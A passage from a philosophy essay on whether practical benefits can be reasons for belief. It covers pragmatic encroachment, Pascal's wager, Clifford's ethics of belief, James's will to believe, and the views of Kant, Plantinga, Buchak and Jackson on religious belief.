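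Worsnip's worry about the "counter-epistemic" standard, which has authority only over someone who wants to believe falsehoods, applies here. If the epistemic standard has no more authority than the counter-epistemic one over someone indifferent to the truth, it is unclear why we should criticise her for ignoring it. Maguire and Woods can answer that people usually have excellent practical reasons to believe correctly and hardly ever have reasons to believe falsehoods. This explains why we care about the epistemic standard and not the other, but it doesn't explain why we should criticise someone who has no use for the truth on a particular matter.

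In *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, Carter draws on Ernest Sosa's work to compare beliefs to basketball shots. A person's belief succeeds if it is true, is justified if she forms it competently, and amounts to knowledge if it is true because she formed it competently. None of this implies that she had any reason to form the belief, just as a shot's being skilful does not imply that the player had any reason to take it.

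Worsnip replies to Carter that a proposition can merit belief, whereas a ball can't merit a shot. His reply also applies to the comparison with chess. If standards of fittingness provide reasons and mere standards of success don't, we can't conclude from chess that evidence lacks authority. Sosa's model has other critics too, as the subtitle of *Epistemic normativity as autotelic* (2025) shows: *Why suspension and judgment aren't like archery*.

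Maguire and Woods could agree that a pouncing tiger merits fear and still say that a person ought not to fear it if tigers attack the fearful. Worsnip doesn't have to deny this, because a reason can be outweighed. They disagree about cases in which nothing practical is at stake. Maguire and Woods accept that if there is no practical reason to have a correct belief about some matter, a person has no more authoritative reason to hold the correct belief than the incorrect one. So someone who has decisive evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City, and is considering the question, would do no worse overall to believe that there are 12. This is hard to accept, because the evidence is the only consideration and all of it supports 5,327.

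### When a mistake would be costly

Some philosophers think practical matters also affect what it is *epistemically* rational to believe, which they call pragmatic encroachment. Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Explanation of Pragmatic Encroachment*, discusses a well-known pair of cases. Hannah and her wife drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, meaning to deposit their pay, and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago and concludes that it will be open tomorrow. In one case, the couple have no bills due. In the other, they will probably lose their house if they don't deposit the money by Saturday. Many philosophers judge that Hannah's belief is rational in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence is the same.

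Steglich-Petersen's explanation relies on two epistemic aims, believing the truth and avoiding falsehood, which can matter to different degrees. Suspending judgement always avoids a false belief but never provides a true one, so the case for suspending gets stronger as mistakes become worse. In the simple model of true and false beliefs, if a false belief is c times as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe a proposition only if its probability exceeds c/(1 + c). Suppose Hannah's memory makes it 85% likely that the bank will be open. If c is 2 when she has no bills, she needs a probability above 67%, and she has it. If c is 50 when her house is at stake, she needs more than 98%, and should suspend judgement.

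Schroeder explains the cases differently. He thinks only evidence can be an epistemic reason to believe something, but that the bad consequences of acting on a false belief can be an epistemic reason to suspend judgement. Steglich-Petersen objects that a bad consequence of believing that the bank will be open should also count directly against that belief, and in favour of every alternative that avoids the consequence, including believing that the bank will be *closed*. Schroeder also has to weigh evidence against bad consequences, the kind of comparison Berker finds so hard. On Steglich-Petersen's account, the probability has no weight of its own and only determines how much of each aim's weight passes to each attitude.

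Anyone who lets costs affect epistemic rationality has to explain why bribes don't affect it too. Steglich-Petersen considers an offer of $1 million for believing that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged. The money is payable whether or not the belief is true, so the offer gives nobody a reason to want the truth about the election. It is therefore not an epistemic reason for the belief, though it may be a practical one.

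Prizes for true beliefs are harder to exclude. A true belief that a lottery number will win could be worth a fortune, while a true belief that it won't win is worth almost nothing. Steglich-Petersen replies that epistemic reasons come from the aim of having a true belief about *whether* the number will win, which either belief could achieve. This aim always gives more support to the more probable belief. High stakes therefore can't make it epistemically rational to believe that an unlikely number will win, though they can affect whether a person should believe or suspend judgement.

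The benefits of a true belief can lower the amount of evidence a person needs for it. Suppose a game show pays a contestant $1 million for a true belief about how a coin has landed, and nothing happens to her if she gets it wrong. The coin is slightly biased, with a 51% chance of heads. On Steglich-Petersen's account, it seems to be epistemically rational for her to believe that the coin landed heads. He accepts that benefits can lower the evidence needed in this way, and says that if the harm of a mistake can raise it, it is hard to see why the value of a truth couldn't lower it. But most of us would say that the contestant has a good reason to guess heads and no good reason to be convinced of it.

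This result may be a reason to doubt that stakes affect epistemic rationality. Jessica Brown, Jennifer Nagel and other sceptics reject this idea, and Kelly's distinction between responding to evidence and looking for more suggests another account of Hannah's mistake. Her memory makes it 85% likely that the bank will be open, whatever she owes. When little depends on it, a 15% chance of a wasted trip isn't worth an hour in a queue. When she could lose her house, she should ring the bank to check or join the queue, and she can do either while remaining just as confident.

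## What the distinction means for religious belief

Hannah can ring her bank to find out whether it will be open on Saturday. Nobody has so quick a way to find out whether God exists, and many people think a great deal depends on what they believe about it. Philosophers who discuss religious belief have therefore often appealed to considerations other than evidence. Someone who asks whether it is rational to believe in God may be asking any of four questions:

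- Does the evidence support the claim that God exists?
- Would believing it be beneficial?
- Is it rational to try to acquire the belief?
- If someone acquires it, is the resulting belief rational?

Suppose a widower thinks the evidence for God is poor but expects that faith would comfort him. It may be rational for him to start going to church. If he hears a good argument there and believes because of it, his belief may be rational too. If he comes to believe merely because he gets used to the idea, he has no better grounds for believing than he had at the start. Similarly, a woman who thinks the evidence for God is strong but can't sleep for fear of hell might have good reason to try to stop believing.

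In Kelly's experience, people who think religious belief is intellectually bankrupt also tend to think it does more harm than good, while those who find the case for it compelling tend to think it does good. He suspects that people generally fit their views of a belief's evidence and its benefits to each other, though he doesn't know which they adjust to match the other. Either way, this could lead them to underestimate how often well-supported beliefs are harmful and badly supported ones useful.

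Some of this pattern is reasonable. If God rewards believers, evidence that God exists is also evidence that believing is beneficial. But historians can study the comfort, charity and persecution that religions have produced in this life whether or not God exists, and it would be odd if their findings always matched the position with the better arguments. Someone can consistently be an atheist who thinks that religion makes people kinder, or a believer who thinks that it often makes them cruel.

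### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that people should "wager" that he does because of what they stand to gain. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson distinguishes such pragmatic arguments, which conclude that you ought to believe in God, from traditional arguments that he exists.

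Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that God exists. Believing in him would gain her 1,000,000 units of value if he exists and lose her 100 if he doesn't.

| | God exists (1%) | God doesn't exist (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | 1,000,000 | −100 | 9,901 |
| Don't believe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of believing is 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 100, or 9,901, so belief is an excellent bet. She has learned that the belief would be valuable to her, but her credence is still 1%, and she still has strong reason to think the belief false. With these values, belief would be worth having at any credence above about 0.01%.

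In Pascal's main version the reward is infinite. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of believing if he doesn't, the expected value of believing is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞,

however small p is, provided it is above zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains, Pascal had first argued from the assumption that God is as likely to exist as not. The infinite reward makes that assumption unnecessary, although the argument still doesn't move an atheist whose credence is exactly zero.

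If the reward is infinite, wagering for God also has no higher expected value than many other actions. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek point out that someone who tosses a coin, and wagers for God only if it lands heads, has an infinite expected value too, since half of infinity is infinity. So does someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that she will end up believing anyway. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe how a finite reward could avoid this problem. Pascal has only finitely many possible readers, so one of them has the smallest positive credence that God exists, and a large enough finite reward will make belief a good bet even for that reader. With finite values, tossing the coin is worth only half as much as wagering outright.

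The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did, and J. L. Mackie added Anabaptists, Mormons and worshippers of Kali and Odin. There might also be a god who punishes people who wager for him. Suppose the woman thinks there is also a 1% chance that such a god exists, and that she would lose 1,000,000 if he did and she believed. The two large amounts cancel out, and believing is worth −98. If she thinks the chance is only 0.5%, believing is worth about 4,900.

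Defenders of the wager usually answer that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposes that when several gods offer infinite rewards, people should bet on the most probable one. He and William Lycan argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simpler than its rivals and so more likely to be true. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, hold that the many-gods and coin-tossing objections are problems of form, not substance. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks the many-gods objection can be defeated but then revived. If the wager depends on which god is most probable, people have to look at the evidence before they can work out the benefits of belief.

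Pascal imagines a reader who accepts the argument but can't believe. He advises this reader to do what believers do, such as taking holy water and having masses said, and to weaken the passions that prevent belief. Since these are actions, the wager is most plausible as an argument for trying to acquire the belief. The attempt can be worth making even though it may fail. If the woman has only a 10% chance of coming to believe, and trying leaves her 100 worse off if God doesn't exist, whether or not she succeeds, the expected value of trying is 1,000 − 99, or 901.

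Pascal's view of the resulting belief is less clear. He admits that religious practice will "deaden your acuteness", and his French verb suggests becoming like an animal, which his contemporaries thought lacked reason. If the practice works by dulling the reader's judgement, the reader may be rational to begin it and still end up with an irrational belief. But Pascal also thinks passions keep the reader from believing. If they have been distorting the reader's view of the evidence, calming them might help the reader judge it better. Either way, by the test Kelly applies to an agnostic who trains herself to believe, the benefits are her reason for the training, not for the belief.

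Hájek and Jackson mention that a person can also wager by acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment, without necessarily believing. This kind of wager requires no belief that goes beyond the evidence. Whether it would earn the reward is a theological question.

### Clifford's ship-owner

Some critics object to the wager on moral grounds. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the most famous argument of this kind in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). In his example, a ship-owner is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship that he knows is old, not very well built and often in need of repair. He wonders whether he ought to have it overhauled at great expense, but overcomes his doubts by recalling that it has survived many voyages and by trusting in Providence. He watches the ship leave without worry, and when it sinks he collects the insurance money.

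Clifford says the owner is guilty of the passengers' deaths because, although he sincerely believed the ship was safe, he had "no right to believe" it given what he knew about the ship. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

Clifford thinks the owner was wrong both to send out the ship without an inspection and to believe it was safe. To the objection that only the action was wrong, he replies that someone who is already convinced can't investigate fairly. He also thinks that even the most private belief affects other people. Parents pass beliefs on to their children, and believing without good evidence makes a person a little more credulous each time. Clifford compares this to stealing a small sum, which may not harm the victim but makes the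 thief dishonest, and a society of thieves could not last.

Clifford defends following the evidence by pointing to the harm people do when they don't. His principle is a moral answer to the question about acquisition, since it concerns how a person may acquire and keep beliefs. It doesn't settle whether there is sufficient evidence for God. His argument also seems too weak to show that believing without sufficient evidence is always wrong. A dying man who consoles himself with a groundless belief and never mentions it to anyone will hardly have time to become credulous or mislead others. By Kelly's standard, his belief is still epistemically irrational, whether or not it harms anyone.

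Clifford's principle applies to unbelief as well. He condemns anyone who avoids books and people that might cast doubt on what they were taught as children, which includes an atheist's son who refuses to read theologians. In another example, campaigners accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, and Clifford blames the campaigners for listening to prejudice when they could easily have found the evidence.

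Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, asks what would follow if we applied Clifford's principle consistently. Most people have firm opinions about politics and morality on which the evidence is disputed, and they can't fairly hold religious believers to a stricter standard than they hold themselves. Zamulinski, in *The Cliffordian Virtue*, defends a disposition to try to live by Clifford's ethics and sees no necessary conflict between it and religion. Pasnau, in *Belief in a Fallen World*, thinks that people who want meaningful lives can't always be guided by the evidence, least of all in religion. Like Clifford, Pasnau argues from the effects of belief, but appeals to its benefits rather than its harms.

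Clifford allows people to act on probabilities when they don't have enough evidence for belief, partly because they may get more evidence by acting. His principle therefore allows an agnostic to go to mass to see what she finds there. But he says that it is never lawful to stifle a doubt, so on his view it would be wrong for her to go in order to silence her doubts.

### When James thinks people may believe

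The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture from 1896. James defends a right to believe without sufficient evidence, but only when a choice between two hypotheses meets four conditions:

- It is live, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. James measures this by her willingness to act on them.
- It is forced, meaning that she can't avoid choosing. A choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because she can stay at home.
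- It is momentous, like an invitation to join a polar expedition. The opportunity is unique and a lot is at stake.
- The intellect can't settle it.

When all four conditions are met, James says, our "passional nature", which includes our hopes and fears, may, and must, decide the matter. Someone who leaves the question open for fear of error is also following a passion, and she also risks missing the truth.

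James thinks scientific questions rarely meet these conditions, so scientists can usually wait for evidence. He describes religion as the view that the best things are eternal and that we are better off even now if we believe this. Those who wait for proof lose this benefit as surely as those who disbelieve. James compares them to a man who indefinitely puts off proposing to a woman because he isn't perfectly sure she will turn out to be an angel.

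James traces his disagreement with Clifford to two aims that people can rank differently, believing truth and avoiding error. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. In the simple model in which a false belief is c times as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe whatever is more probable than c/(1 + c). If Clifford sets c at 99, he needs a probability above 99%. If James sets c at ½, he needs only 33%, so when God's existence is 50% likely, he may believe either that God exists or that God doesn't, and can let his feelings decide, as he wants. But with the same value of c, someone whose two friends disagree about how many books are in an office could believe whichever friend she liked. James can answer that we should care more about avoiding error in trivial matters like this one. That makes the evidence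 a person needs depend on how much is at stake, as philosophers who accept pragmatic encroachment think it does.

The conditions don't cover the woman whose credence is 1%, since her evidence points strongly to one answer. James is also unimpressed by Pascal's calculation. He thinks a faith adopted for such reasons would lack the inner soul of faith, and that God might take particular pleasure in denying these believers their reward. But Pascal's argument may complete the faith of someone who already leans towards masses and holy water.

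It is still hard to see how losing a benefit by waiting could make it rational to believe one thing and not the other. Believing in God doesn't make him exist, but James's best examples are about beliefs that help make themselves true. If I assume you like me, I will be friendlier, and you are more likely to come to like me. Railway passengers who trust one another to resist can defeat a few robbers.

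James also suggests that God might withhold evidence from people who won't meet him halfway, much as a man who demands proof of everyone's word will make few friends. If so, a rule against believing before one has evidence could permanently cut a person off from the truth, and James says such a rule would be irrational. This is a serious objection to Clifford if the evidence comes only to those who already believe. But if sincere prayer and an open mind are enough, a person can meet God halfway without believing anything beyond her evidence.

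James concludes that the resulting belief is legitimate, partly because of its benefits. His conditions also allow a person to decide against God. He doubts that unbelievers are always as guided by evidence as they say. He suggests that Clifford rejects Christianity because it was never a live possibility for him, rather than because the evidence is insufficient. He says much the same about his own audience, who believe in democracy and Protestant Christianity mostly because these opinions are prestigious.

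### Kant's practical grounds

Immanuel Kant holds that morality can justify certain beliefs, which he called postulates of practical reason. As Kelly explains, Kant thinks we can never prove that we have free will in the way metaphysicians hoped to, but that belief in free will is rational because we can't fully obey the moral law without it. God's existence is another postulate. Roughly, Kant argues that morality requires us to work for a world in which people are as happy as they deserve to be, and that we can regard such a world as possible only if there is a God to bring it about.

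Pascal's reason to believe is hypothetical, since it applies only to people who want the reward. But on Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, which Kelly follows, the moral law justifies the belief partly because the law binds people whatever they want. So if Kant is right, there are categorical reasons for belief that are not evidence. Kelly's claim that epistemic reasons are categorical doesn't imply that all practical reasons are hypothetical.

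Like James, Kant is defending the resulting belief. But a critic could object that needing a belief in order to behave well doesn't make it more likely to be true. A Kantian might reply that we must be free because we have duties, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't. But this is an argument that the belief in freedom is true, so it bears on the question about evidence. The Kantian might say instead that a moral person need only act on the supposition that God exists. Kelly could accept this, but supposing that God exists is weaker than believing it.

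### Plantinga and Buchak

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, argues that someone who believes in God without an argument need not be relying on the benefits of belief, though the contrast between evidence and benefit can suggest otherwise. In his view, belief in God can be "properly basic", meaning that a person can rationally hold it without inferring it from anything else. I rationally believe that I had breakfast this morning without inferring it from my other beliefs. In the same way, someone who looks at the night sky or feels guilty about a cruel remark may simply find herself believing that God made the stars or disapproves of what she said.

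The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Epistemology*, following the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, similarly suggests that religious experience could be grounds for belief in God even if every argument for God failed. Kelly's view is compatible with this. He grants that some rational beliefs, such as his belief that 2 + 2 = 4, don't get their rationality from supporting considerations, and evidence can include experience as well as argument.

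A common objection is that people could defend any belief in this way, including Linus's belief in the Great Pumpkin in the *Peanuts* comics. Plantinga answers that allowing some beliefs to be basic doesn't commit him to allowing all of them. He later argued that if God exists, God has probably given people a capacity to become aware of him, and beliefs that come from this capacity when it is working properly can amount to knowledge. If there is no God, there is presumably no such capacity. So on Plantinga's account, we can't fully settle whether belief in God has the standing it needs for knowledge without settling whether God exists. An atheist who simply finds it obvious that the universe has no maker could make a parallel claim and add that, if she is right, people's sense of God comes from something other than God.

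Lara Buchak's account of faith is about action more than belief. In her view, having faith in a claim involves being willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence. A man who has faith in his wife, for example, won't hire a detective before buying a house with her. Buchak thinks this can be rational even though, by Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice. The theorem assumes that people maximise expected value, and she thinks a rational person may instead give extra weight to bad outcomes.

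Suppose a novice is 90% confident that God exists. Taking her vows is worth 100 to her if he does and 0 if he doesn't, while leaving the convent is worth 60 either way. She is cautious, so she multiplies each possible gain by the square of its probability. The vows are then worth 0.9² × 100 = 81. A friend offers her a book of arguments, which has a 25% chance of lowering her confidence to 72% and a 75% chance of raising it to 96%. At 72%, the vows would be worth only about 52, so she would leave. If she reads the book, she therefore has a 97% chance of getting at least 60 and a 72% chance of getting 40 more, which she values at

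0.97² × 60 + 0.72² × 40 ≈ 77.

This is less than 81, so she does better to take her vows without reading the book. Reading it could mislead her into giving up a life that was right for her. If she simply maximised expected value, she would take her vows whatever the book said, and reading it would do her no harm.

Faith of this kind doesn't require her to believe anything beyond her evidence, since her credence stays at 90%. It also depends on that credence being high, because at 1% the vows would be worth almost nothing to her. Clifford would accept her acting on a probability but would dislike her leaving the book unread. An equally cautious atheist who is 90% confident that there is no God could have the same reason to commit herself to a secular life without reading any more theology.

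Someone who takes Pascal's wager may have more in common with a person of faith than James thought. In *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager* (2023), Jackson argues that many wagerers have genuine faith, because they commit themselves to God, have some confidence that he exists and want it to be true. Those whose credence is too low for faith can still hope. The woman whose credence is 1% could go to church in hope, without trying to convince herself of something she thinks is almost certainly false.

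### Evidence that permits more than one view

Jackson has also defended the belief itself. *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager* (2021) starts from the idea that the same evidence can sometimes permit one person to take more than one attitude to a claim. In an example Jackson takes from Blake Roeber, you walk towards a brown object in a distant tree that could be a bird or a plastic bag. At first you should suspend judgement, at some point closer in you may either suspend judgement or believe that it is a bird, and when you get close you should believe that it is a bird.

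Her argument has three steps:

1. If evidence can permit one person to take more than one attitude, many people's evidence about God does so.
2. People whose evidence permits both belief and agnosticism can often come to believe fairly directly, for example by concentrating on the evidence in favour.
3. Since their evidence permits the belief, it is epistemically rational.

To support the first step, Jackson cites the long history of arguments on both sides and disagreement among well-informed people. In one survey, roughly 70% of professional philosophers were atheists and 15% were theists, but around 70% of philosophers of religion were theists. She also asks readers whether they would be irrational to hold a different view of God given their evidence, and expects most to say no.

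Disagreement on its own doesn't show that the evidence permits both answers. Two doctors can disagree about a difficult X-ray even when only one of them has read it correctly. The example of the bird isn't conclusive either, because there may be a precise point at which you ought to start believing, even if nobody can tell where it is. And a person can respond to inconclusive evidence with a credence of about 50%, so they don't need the benefits of belief to choose between believing and disbelieving.

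Jackson acknowledges that Clifford's ship-owner concentrated on the favourable evidence, but thinks doing so needn't be bad. If you have formed a poor opinion of a new colleague on little evidence, you might do well to focus on signs that she is kind. That seems right, though in this case you would be correcting a belief that went beyond your evidence. Kelly separates the motive for an investigation from the way a person conducts it. Someone who wants to believe in God, and investigates for that reason, can still weigh the evidence fairly. If her wish makes her give more weight to evidence that God exists, her resulting belief may not be epistemically rational.

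Jackson also uses Leary's example of Mary, a sceptical student who decides she would be happier if she believed in God. This makes her more receptive to the arguments of Aquinas and Anselm, and she comes to believe. Leary concludes that the benefits of a belief can motivate someone to hold it. Kelly could say that Mary bases her belief on the arguments, and that the benefits only affected how persuasive she found them. If so, her belief is rational only if the arguments are good enough. Jackson's defence also implies that a believer who finds faith a burden, and whose evidence permits agnosticism, could rationally become an agnostic for the relief.

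### What follows for believers and unbelievers

If instrumentalism is true, people with the same evidence about God can have different epistemic reasons. Suppose two sisters have the same evidence, which makes God's existence 30% likely. One wants to know whether God exists. The other doesn't care, but she loves the church choir. If epistemic reasons depend on having the goal of truth, the evidence gives only the first sister a reason not to believe. If any goal can ground an epistemic reason, and believing would make the second sister happier in the choir, she has a reason to believe. Pascal's calculation would then bear on whether her belief is rational. An atheist who would lose his friends if he converted would have a similar reason to go on disbelieving.

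Unlike Kelly, who doesn't care whether Russell was left-handed, most people care about God, so an instrumentalist can say that they have reasons to follow the evidence about God. But many care for the sake of comfort, family or belonging, and these goals don't give them a reason to want the truth if it would be unwelcome.

Even an instrumentalist who counts only the goal of truth may have to accept a version of the wager. In *An Epistemic Version of Pascal's Wager*, Jackson imagines having unlimited time to question an all-knowing being. If epistemic goodness is more fundamental than epistemic rightness, as epistemic consequentialists hold, the prospect of learning so much gives people an epistemic reason to believe in God. Suppose the woman who is 1% confident that God exists values a true belief at 1 and a false one at −9. For her, the belief alone has an expected value of about −8.9. If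 God's existence would also mean that believing brought her a million truths in heaven, that adds 10,000 to the expected value. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd can count it against instrumentalism, along with the case of the scientist who would believe in God to get a grant. An instrumentalist could avoid the conclusion by limiting the goal to truths believed now, but that restriction also has problems.

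If Kelly is right, the same evidence gives both sisters a reason not to believe, and the second sister's love of the choir doesn't change that reason. This doesn't establish how strong the evidence for God is, and the example could just as well have used 3% or 90% instead of 30%. Kelly's argument against instrumentalism also leaves open whether the benefits of faith are a further kind of reason for belief, and whether there is an overall answer when evidence and benefit conflict, which Feldman denies.

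Kelly's view implies that a person's wishes about God are not evidence for or against God's existence. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God. His hope gives him no reason to think he is right, just as a widower's wish for comfort gives the widower no reason to think that God exists. But if Nagel bases his disbelief on good arguments, being glad of the conclusion doesn't make his disbelief less rational. The same is true of a believer who is glad to have found good arguments for God.
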